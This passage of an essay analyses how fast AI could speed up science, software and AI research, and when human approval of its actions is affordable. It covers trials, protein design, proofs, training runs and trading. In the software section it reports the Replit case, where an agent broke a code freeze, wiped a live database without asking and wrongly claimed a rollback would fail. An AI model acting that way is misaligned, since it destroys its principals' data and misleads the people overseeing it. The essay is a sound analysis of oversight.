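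Clinical trials fall between these cases. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, since a small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for comparing two treatments by the share of patients who recover. The number of patients needed in each group is about

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average recovery rate and d is the difference between the two groups. If a drug raises recovery from 50% to 55%, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If it raises recovery to 80%, 40 are enough, and a few hospitals could find them quickly. An AI that designs better drugs can shorten trials in this way without making any patient recover sooner. It can't do the same for a question such as how many patients are alive after five years.

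The trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine, which had more than 40,000 participants, took less than four months in 2020 to reach its main result. The researchers had to wait until enough participants caught the disease, and the final analysis counted 170 cases. The cases came quickly because the virus was spreading fast. At half the infection rate, reaching 170 cases would have taken about twice as long.

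Some readers in the online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* thought Amodei had overestimated how slow the world is. One asked how anybody could be confident that a bottleneck could not be avoided, when AI would devote more intellectual work to it than civilisation has spent on any topic. Another expected human-like robots to make experiments at least ten times faster than if AI had to work through people. That is plausible where most of an experiment's time goes to moving samples, booking machines and waiting for deliveries. But in the rat study, robots would save only the few minutes a day that someone spends on feeding and weighing.

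### Learning inside organisations

Institutions can also make a fast AI wait. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025) is a debate about how much this matters between Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn a job by doing it inside real organisations. Developers must wait for the system to meet unusual cases, and customers may not want to suffer from its mistakes while it learns. The obstacle is greatest where mistakes do the most harm. A research assistant that writes a poor report wastes some reading time, but a shopping agent that orders the wrong thing spends somebody's money.

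Cotra replies that practice elsewhere might carry over. An AI that had already played ten million rounds of various video games might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. A firm that handles 1,000 cases a week would need 192 years to handle ten million cases, but only ten weeks to handle 10,000. Narayanan agrees that success of this kind, or truly convincing simulations, would count against the idea of a speed limit, and suggests looking for a real-world skill that developers have taught almost entirely in a laboratory. But even a system that needs few examples has to wait for each one to finish, and it could take two years to learn whether a contract held up in court.

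Cotra also points out that slow adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, determine when AI will have changed everything, but not when it will first do serious harm. People with illegitimate aims don't wait for a regulator's approval. Institutional delay therefore adds the most time for approval in cases where people were already willing to seek it.

Part of this delay is the wait for human approval. Ethics committees decide whether a trial may start, regulators decide whether a drug may go on sale, and planning authorities decide where a factory may stand. Amodei considers much of the bureaucracy around trials unnecessary and thinks regulators could arguably have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. If so, efforts to make the world respond faster will partly involve seeking fewer or quicker approvals, and it is misleading to count all the time that institutions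 take as a natural limit on the AI.

### What AI has shortened in protein design

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) observed that AI's major gains came more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress in biology depends on laboratory work. Protein design now allows a more exact comparison of the steps involved. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen spot on another molecule, which is how many modern drugs work. Someone has to design the binder, make it and test whether it attaches.

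The design step has become much shorter. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), designing protein binders has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Anthropic's models designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. The research organisation Biohub reported in May 2026 that its software had finished a search for binders to five targets in days instead of several months. But two outside companies had to make and test Anthropic's proteins, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that making and testing still takes weeks, whatever the software.

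Suppose design takes eight weeks and testing takes three. If an AI cuts design to one day, the total falls from eleven weeks to just over three. A scientist who takes a day to approve the designs before the laboratory makes them adds less than 5% to the new total.

A more accurate designer might save time by making the test unnecessary, but current success rates are too low for that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes designs that a general-purpose model produced by reasoning and writing code. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 small binders for five human proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) showed signs of binding. Eighteen of the 35 bound the same target, and one target had a single success. Specialised programs had already assigned the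 sequences and removed the less promising candidates, so about nine in ten of the designs that passed the software screening failed in the laboratory.

If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of success, a team would need to test 26 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one binder. At Anthropic's best rate of 35%, it would need to test seven. The laboratory makes and tests all the designs in a batch at the same time, so seven take roughly as many weeks as 26. Better design therefore makes the batch cheaper, but it saves time mainly when the team would otherwise need a second batch.

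The model did better at the easier task of writing a new sequence for a known protein shape. For one target, 85% of its designs bound, and for another, 62% did. Faisal points out that OpenAI published no data on how tightly the proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic. OpenAI next plans to test whether the proteins do anything useful once attached. Tests in cells, rats and patients come after that.

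An automated laboratory can shorten the testing as well. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the older model GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots carry out the experiments, and asked it to find a cheaper way to make proteins. It tested mixtures that contain the protein-making machinery of cells but no living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best and a 27% higher yield. The automated system designed the experiments, ran them, analysed the data and proposed the next hypotheses. According to OpenAI, it tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds.

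ManufacturingTomorrow reports that the six rounds took six months, or about a month each on average. Reactions of this kind usually run for hours, so the rest of each month presumably went on preparing materials, waiting for equipment and fixing procedures. Better automation could reduce that time. Running thousands of mixtures at once had already saved far more. If each reaction took four hours, robots running 36,000 of them one at a time would need more than 16 years. The rounds had to run in sequence because each used the results of the last. A person who took a day to approve each new round would have added about six days to the six months.

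### Ways to avoid an experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think that a fast mind would do much better than this. They reply to the slow-world argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that fast minds must sometimes wait, and that thinking a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster. But they argue that thought and experiments are partly interchangeable, so a fast mind will use its extra thinking to reduce the number of experiments it needs.

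Sometimes a fast thinker can avoid waiting because existing data already contain the answer. For example, engineers can train robot-steering software largely in simulation because they know enough from earlier observations about how objects move. At other times, a bit more thought leads to a quicker test that is just as reliable.

Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace a slow, reliable one. Suppose a test gives the right answer 70% of the time. If a laboratory runs 25 of them at once and accepts the majority result, it will be right about 98% of the time, provided the tests fail independently. If all 25 use mouse cells, and the drug being tested acts on something that only human cells have, they will probably all be wrong.

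Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest running many tests at once in a way that leaves the data tangled, then untangling it by thinking, which takes a fast thinker little time. In an old puzzle, one of a thousand samples contains a poison, and the test for it takes a day. One could test a mixture of half the samples, then half of the suspect half, and keep halving, which finds the poison after ten tests on ten successive days. Another way is to number the samples from 0 to 999 in binary, using ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every sample with a 1 as its first digit, the second every sample with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. The laboratory can test all ten mixtures at once, so the results arrive after one day instead of ten. Reading each positive result as a 1 and each negative as a 0 gives the number of the poisoned sample.

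The next idea is to build a faster instrument. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, an AI might order a single bacterium that contains the genes to make them all, or one that responds to radio signals. Such an instrument takes time to build and test, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more time later. If a project has six month-long rounds left, and a tool that takes two months to build would cut each round to five days, the project finishes in three months instead of six. Such tools are therefore far more useful in a long programme with many rounds than in a single trial.

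Finally, an AI could list its ten best guesses about how the world works and build something that functions under all of them. This may be practical when one fact is in doubt, but six uncertain facts with ten possibilities each give a million combinations. The builder then needs a design that doesn't depend much on which combination is true.

### How far the historical examples go

Yudkowsky and Soares support their argument with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the mapping took place in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. The example shows that intelligent people can make an instrument much faster while a project is under way. But the project still took 13 years, because the improvements took most of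 that time to arrive. It also left out about 8% of the genome, which was unreadable with the methods available in 2003 and which other scientists completed only in 2022.

The history of DNA sequencing since the Human Genome Project supports Yudkowsky and Soares better than the project itself does. A modern machine can read a human genome in about a day. Sequencing could be sped up this much because a machine can read millions of fragments at once. No comparable method would let researchers observe ten years of a patient's life in less than ten years.

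Their second example is general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that the sun's gravity bent the starlight as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the eight-year wait for this test held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could already see that the theory was right. It explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier and that Newton's theory got wrong.

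In 1911, eight years before the 1919 eclipse, Einstein published his first figure for the bending of starlight, which was half the correct one. A German expedition went to Crimea to check it at the eclipse of 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians detained the astronomers. Had they succeeded, they would have found Einstein wrong. He doubled the figure in 1915 by completing the theory, without any new measurement. This is good evidence both that people can correct their mistakes by reasoning and that a brilliant thinker's confident prediction can be wrong by a factor of two.

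Mercury also shows why old data can mislead. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by an unseen planet, and observers promptly found Neptune. In 1859 he explained Mercury's drift the same way, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet, Vulcan, that did not exist. The two inferences were equally reasonable, and astronomers learned which planet was real by searching for them with telescopes.

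Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with satellites could have tested Einstein's theory in less than a day by comparing clocks. That is true once the satellites exist, but building the first ones took decades of work on rockets. They also cite GPS as a case of preparing for both outcomes, with one clock that followed Einstein's theory and one that didn't. NTS-2, a GPS test satellite launched in 1977, used a clock with a relativity correction that engineers could switch on. They left the correction off for about 20 days to measure how fast the clock ran before switching it on. Preparing for both outcomes let them launch before they knew the answer, but they still ran the test.

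The third example compares software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because a failed attempt costs little. Engineers who build probes can't, so they think much longer beforehand, pack in as many instruments as possible and make them controllable from Earth. People do replace trials with thought when trials are expensive, but these engineers still test the parts exhaustively on the ground, and the extra thought doesn't shorten the journey. New Horizons took nine and a half years to reach Pluto. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a mirror of the wrong shape. Two simpler tests had revealed the flaw, but the makers trusted a more precise, wrongly assembled instrument, and NASA had decided against an expensive test of the complete optics. Astronauts could fit corrective optics in 1993 because the designers had planned for repairs.

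### Smaller and faster machines

An AI that must act in the physical world might still be able to act faster by using a smaller body. Bostrom suggests that fast minds would suit very small bodies or virtual worlds, and the economist Robin Hanson developed the physical argument for small bodies in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated human brains. A limb half as long as another, with the same shape and material, can swing and stop in roughly half the time. A mind 1,000 times faster than a human's would therefore suit a body about 1,000 times shorter, or just under two millimetres tall.

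Speeding up a machine without shrinking it is much harder. A laboratory robot that moves a two-kilogram load half a metre in one second, accelerating for the first half of the distance and braking for the second, reaches a top speed of 1 metre a second. To make the same move in a hundredth of a second, it must reach 100 metres a second. That takes 10,000 times the kinetic energy, as it would for a drone flying a hundred times faster. The motor has only five thousandths of a second to supply that energy, so its average power must rise a millionfold, from 2 watts to 2 million. The load would experience about 2,000 times the force of gravity, and liquid would spill out of any open test tube.

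If the robot, its load and the distance all shrink a hundredfold as well, the top speed stays at 1 metre a second and the force falls to about 20 times gravity, which largely removes the problem. Small devices also help with chemistry, because liquids mix by diffusion 10,000 times faster over a distance 100 times shorter. But a human cell in a tiny chamber still takes about a day to divide, and a tiny robot cannot carry a patient or lift a reactor vessel. Fast minds will therefore get the most from chips, molecules and software, and will have to deal with people, animals and buildings at close to today's speeds.

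### What approval loses when a test disappears

Yudkowsky and Soares's essay is about how quickly AI could gain technological power. It does not discuss approval, but the methods it describes affect approval directly. In the puzzle of the poisoned sample, the slow plan has nine nights on which somebody could look at the latest result and stop the search. The fast plan has no such nights, though a person can still approve it beforehand. That person must judge all ten mixtures at once, and the reason for each is harder to see.

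The same is true of the AI that orders one bacterium in place of many drugs. Narayanan would rather guard against AI-assisted biological weapons by screening the materials people order for synthesis than by pausing AI development. A supplier who receives fifty orders has fifty chances to notice something odd, but only one if a single order contains everything. A genome designed to produce fifty substances is also much harder to check than a request for any one of them.

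A test also gives the approver evidence besides the AI's own explanation. After a month-long experiment on mice, the scientist can see whether the animals are healthy, even if the AI's theory is too complicated to follow. If the AI skips the experiment because it is confident of the result, the scientist has only its explanation. Giving the scientist more time to decide cannot make up for the missing evidence, though a smaller experiment might.

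People can decide how many stops to keep. Imagine a £1 million research programme with a one-in-ten chance of resting on a mistake that the first results would expose. Run as a single step, it has an expected loss of £100,000. Divided into five equal stages, with someone reading the results before the next one starts, it would lose only the first stage to the mistake, and the expected loss falls to £20,000. If each approval costs £4,000 in delay and staff time, five cost another £20,000. In general, with n stages, a chance of error q, a total budget C and a cost D for each approval, the expected cost is

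n × D + q × C / n

which is lowest when n is the square root of q × C / D. Here that is exactly five, for a total of £40,000, compared with £104,000 for one approval and one large step.

Faster instruments change this result by making each idle day more expensive. If D rises fourfold to £16,000, the best number of stages is only two or three. Waiting a day for approval adds little to a thirty-day experiment, but it adds 20% to a five-day one and would make a one-hour experiment 25 times as long. The methods Yudkowsky and Soares describe would thus make some laboratory work more like the software test, where approval takes up most of the cycle.

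They would not create a deadline, however. A drug factory that an AI proposes today, for example, can usually still go ahead next week. If the organisation spends a week on review, it gives up some of the time it has saved. Space agencies routinely make that choice. They cannot test a whole mission before flying it, so they hold formal design reviews that a project must pass before it moves on, with the last shortly before launch.

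## How much waiting is there in mathematics, software and AI research?

Mathematics and software involve little waiting, because a computer can often check a result within minutes. AI research involves more, because a large training run can last for months. Even a ten-minute approval can take longer than the work in these fields, so any harm from making a fast AI wait for people should be greatest there. But a wait that is long compared with the work does not always cause a loss, and very few decisions in these fields must be made before someone has time to consider them.

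### Mathematics

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The best known is Lean. It usually takes seconds or minutes to check a proof, whereas human referees can take months over a long paper. An AI using Lean can therefore try a step, find that it fails, and try another, hundreds of times a day, without human help.

Within a few months, AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it in November 2026 while working with the company's internal Claude models. The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Those results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing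 each, on average, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026).

People need far longer. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses from the first days after the release. One mathematician, Henry Wilton, cared about more than a dozen of the problems and expected to spend months checking and trying to digest the proofs.

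Very little goes wrong during those months. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, and expected useful applications to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. The action window also never closes, because a theorem stays true while people read the proof. Someone who accepts it in November rather than October loses a month of using it.

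Delays add up when one result depends on another. For example, OpenAI's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, relies on two other new results from the same release. If mathematicians took three months to accept each result before the AI could start on the next, a chain of four would take a year instead of half a day. But the AI can build on an unchecked result, provided it marks the new one as provisional. Mathematicians worked this way for decades, proving theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true.

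Mistakes are also fairly easy to undo. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day, and nobody had built anything physical that relied on any of them.

Formal proofs leave people with much less to check. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. One of these results concerns the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Its paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the theorem is only nine lines. A mathematician who trusts Lean can read those nine lines to check that the computer proved the right theorem, and read the paper later.

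Left to Solve, a website that lists 57,410 open problems, extends this to anyone with an AI agent. This is a case of advance authorisation, because a submission that passes the proof checker counts without a person having to judge it.

Most papers have no such checker, and human capacity clearly limits how quickly they can be approved. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. They generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Volunteers moderate the submissions. In October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap.

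The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that human capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month, when researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can get from one question to the next in days. The delay hurts readers who could have used the work sooner. But the limit applies to posting papers, and researchers can go on to the next question while the last paper waits.

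A few mathematical results would need more caution. If someone published a way to break a cipher that banks rely on, criminals could use it immediately, and the author could not take it back. The author should therefore ask for approval before publishing, and has time to do so because the method will still work next week.

### Software

Approving every software test slowed the work a great deal in the earlier example, but people seldom need to approve tests one at a time. An agent that tests a change on a separate copy of a program can crash the copy without harming anyone. The change becomes risky when the agent applies it to the version that customers use.

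Anthropic has described a case, summarised by The Rundown AI, in which Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If the repair had taken 50 tests and the engineer had spent ten minutes approving each one, approval would have taken more than eight hours. A single approval at the end would take ten minutes, and the engineer could see the test results first.

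When agents skip that last question, they can do damage very quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. An earlier case is more worrying because the owner had already told the agent to ask.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. Lemkin's public account gives this sequence:

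1. After more than a week of work, Lemkin declared a freeze and told the agent to make no further changes without permission.
2. The agent saw what looked like an empty database and ran a command to fix it, without asking.
3. The command wiped the live records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.
4. The agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work.
5. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data.

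Nothing required the agent to act that fast. Lemkin had asked for a freeze, so it should not have changed anything, and if the database had been empty, waiting an hour would have done no harm. The agent ran the command immediately because it was able to, and Lemkin's instruction existed only as text in a conversation. A rule that an agent must ask first is much stronger if the database rejects the command until a person confirms it. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones.

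Releases can do damage just as quickly. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which it withdrew at 05:27. In those 78 minutes the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No AI agent was involved, and this time there was some reason to hurry, because the update was part of a system for detecting new methods of attack. But the computers crashed almost as soon as they loaded the file, so if CrowdStrike had sent it to a few thousand machines first and waited half an hour, it would have found the fault before millions of others crashed. The company later began to release such updates in stages.

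Some software decisions are urgent. A shop whose website has failed loses sales every minute, and a company under attack may need to block the intruder before they reach customer records. Most deletions and releases have no such deadline, and an organisation can require approval for them while exempting emergency repairs.

### Experiments, training runs and releases

AI research includes tests that take minutes and decisions that can wait for months. Researchers usually try a new training method on a small model first, which may take minutes or hours. Agents now run many such experiments at once. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising them would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. It is more practical to approve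 a computing budget and a list of permitted experiments in the morning.

A large training run is slower and much more expensive. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days in which Meta trained its largest model on up to 16,384 chips. If managers had taken an extra day to approve the plan, they would have added less than 2% to that time, or nothing if they had done it while engineers were preparing the chips.

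Some decisions have to be made much faster once the run has started. Meta's run stopped 466 times in the 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. If a person had taken ten minutes to approve each restart, the chips would have stood idle for 78 hours, about 6% of the period. These approvals would have added little, because restarting from the last saved copy only continues what managers have already approved. Meta automated most of the restarts, and staff had to intervene heavily only three times.

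A person might still want to stop a training run that is going wrong, but someone or something has to notice the problem first. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had a 79% success rate at checking training runs and 25% at writing the complex code that runs finished models. An agent that fails about one check in five is useful for waking an engineer at night but is a poor substitute for the engineer. Pausing a run is comparatively safe. The chips stand idle, but developers lose little of the training because they save copies of the model as they go.

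The decision to release a finished model leaves the most time, because the model does not degrade while it waits. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then tested and adjusted it for seven months before releasing it in March 2023. How much time a company should take depends partly on how it releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but once the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can keep a copy forever.

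A company's own researchers may use a new model for weeks or months before customers see it, and by then it may have written code for its successor. For a model that helps with AI research, approval before internal use may therefore matter as much as approval before public release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people at the company still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

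### Is AI research itself speeding up?

If AI speeds up the whole research process, people will have less time for these approvals. Most of the evidence on whether this is happening comes from inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished delegated research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, so better models may account for only part of the increase.

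Research as a whole speeds up less than the engineering within it, as Amdahl's law would suggest. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI made engineering work at the leading companies 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times faster. OpenAI's researchers also complained about their agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

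The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

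The figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument. Still, METR had much better access than any earlier outside group, and even the low estimates are above one.

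### Does computing power limit the pace?

One reason to expect limits is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a million copies of a brilliant AI researcher share the same chips, they will have far more ideas than they can test. People who expect rapid acceleration answer that the copies would choose better experiments, learn more from small models and write programs that use the chips more efficiently.

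Economists describe this disagreement with a number called the elasticity of substitution, or σ. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing, σ is the percentage by which a company raises the amount of thinking it uses per unit of computing. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1, which means plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if σ is below 1. At zero, a company needs them in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame.

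A standard formula shows how much this matters. If thinking increases s times while computing power stays fixed, research output increases by a factor of

(p × s^ρ + 1 − p)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

and p is the weight of thinking in research. At σ = 1 this formula breaks down, and the factor becomes s^p. The table uses p = 0.55.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times as much thinking | Output with 1,000 times as much |
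|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 45 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 318 times |

At σ = 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, and more thinking can raise output to at most 2.2 times its starting level, while at σ = 2 output has no ceiling. With ten times as much thinking, output in the two cases differs by a factor of less than three, but with a thousand times as much, it differs by a factor of more than 140.

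Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the mix of researchers and computing power changed as their relative prices changed. Their first calculation gave a σ of about 2.6, which makes the two strong substitutes, and their second gave about zero.

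The first calculation counts all the computing power available for research, while the second counts how many experiments the company could run at the size of its newest models. By the second measure, a company that gets ten times as many chips gains nothing if its models also need ten times as many. The answer depends on whether experiments with small models show what will work in large ones. If they do, a fast thinker can learn a great deal from a modest number of chips. The data cover only four companies and eleven years, which is too little to decide this, and people did nearly all the thinking for most of those years.

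Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, later derived a lower bound for a related number, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. Anthropic had reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and that code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they could then only double their output, by spending all their time on the other work. An eightfold increase is impossible on those assumptions, and Kwa concluded that σ is at least 0.5. The evidence is weaker if much of the extra code is long-winded or barely useful.

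This isn't directly about chips, but Kwa combines it with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to thinking^0.55 × computing^0.45. In Kwa's basic model, each researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive, which the formula converts to progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to METR's later figure for Anthropic, but the match only weakly supports the formula, because both numbers are very uncertain and the σ of 1 in Greenblatt's formula is assumed rather than measured.

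METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so the public evidence still doesn't settle the debate.

A shortage of chips would give people time to review experiments before they run. Suppose agents propose 100 experiments a day but the chips can run only 20. The proposals have to queue anyway, so reviewers delay nothing as long as they always have the next 20 ready. If agents can use reasoning to get by with fewer and shorter experiments, an hour of review will hold up more progress.

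### Which decisions can wait

Most of the decisions in these fields have no closing time. They differ mainly in how much people lose by waiting.

| Decision | Reasonable time for approval | Main cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or publish a proof | Weeks or months | Others use it later |
| Run one test on a copy of a program | Almost none | The agent loses most of its output |
| Delete live data or release an update | Hours or days, except in an emergency | Usually small |
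| Restart an interrupted training run | Almost none | Expensive chips stand idle |
| Start a large training run | Days | Under 2% of a two-month run for each day |
| Release a new model | Weeks or months | Income and research help arrive later |

Individual tests and restarts leave almost no time for human review, but they also have the mildest consequences, so people can approve them in advance without giving up much control. The actions that are hardest to reverse, such as deletions and weight releases, can usually wait at least a few hours.

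Faster research would put the most pressure on the decisions at the bottom of the table. Suppose a company develops a new model every six months and spends four weeks reviewing it before its own researchers may use it. The review takes 15% as long as development, which would rise to 31% if research became twice as fast. If research became ten times as fast, the company could develop the next model in less than three weeks, before the review of the last one ended. It could still wait the full four weeks, because the finished model would be just as useful afterwards, but each review would set it back by more than a generation of progress compared with a competitor that skipped the review.

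## Which markets and physical systems move too fast for case-by-case approval?

In share trading, power grids, nuclear reactors and road traffic, some decisions cannot wait for approval because the chance to act ends before a person could read a request. Decisions in mathematics, software and AI research can nearly always wait, though waiting has drawbacks. If many important tasks are as urgent as those in the first group, case-by-case approval is unlikely to be used much in the future.

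Arvind Narayanan, who debated Ajeya Cotra on AI's speed limits, thinks few systems move too fast for case-by-case approval. He and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that people are slow, but think this doesn't matter in most areas because the work doesn't require very fast reactions or long, high-speed calculations. For the few tasks that do need superhuman speed, such as controlling nuclear reactors, they write that engineers are good at building narrow automatic tools to handle the fast part while people keep control of the whole system.

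Narayanan and Kapoor defend human control but have little faith in case-by-case approval. They call it an extreme form of oversight that usually takes away much of the benefit of automation. Either the approver ends up approving actions without really reviewing them, or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

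### Trading races and sudden price jumps

The shortest deadlines are in share trading. When a share's price differs between exchanges, some firms race to accept outdated offers while the firms that made those offers race to withdraw them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. The messages included failed attempts, which ordinary trading records leave out, so the researchers could see the losers as well as the winners.

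The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's share markets.

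Like a person, a large language model would be too slow to win these races. Erdil estimated 20 milliseconds for one token, which is at least 2,000 times the usual winning margin. Trading firms use much simpler programs, some built into the circuits of a chip, and authorise those programs' trades in advance.

This deadline comes from how exchanges are designed, not from nature. An exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so being first by a millionth of a second is worth money. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that a different design, such as frequent auctions that handle orders in batches, would cut what investors pay for liquidity by 17%.

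Prices can also jump before anyone notices. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) looked for crashes and spikes in American shares that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. An event counted if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%. According to Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*, the study found 18,520 such events between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. An early version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), argued that the market changes character when crashes last less than 650 milliseconds and spikes less than 950. Below those durations, people can no longer take part and machines respond only to one another.

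The jumps are certainly too fast for people, but their cause is less clear. In 2018 Braun, Fiegen and colleagues found that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of the events they studied. A large order can use up all the offers near the current price within milliseconds, even if a person sent it and no other machine reacted. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared several years of American data and also concluded that liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers, plays the dominant role. When one order causes a jump, a person could have reviewed the order before it went out, but could not have approved the market's response.

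### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the start to a fund manager's automated sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

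| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast trading firms, which had bought many of the contracts, sell them again |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The fast firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another |
| 2:45:28 | After a final plunge, the exchange pauses trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |

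The program's instructions made the fall worse. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The fast firms raised that volume by passing contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster even though hardly any new buyers had arrived.

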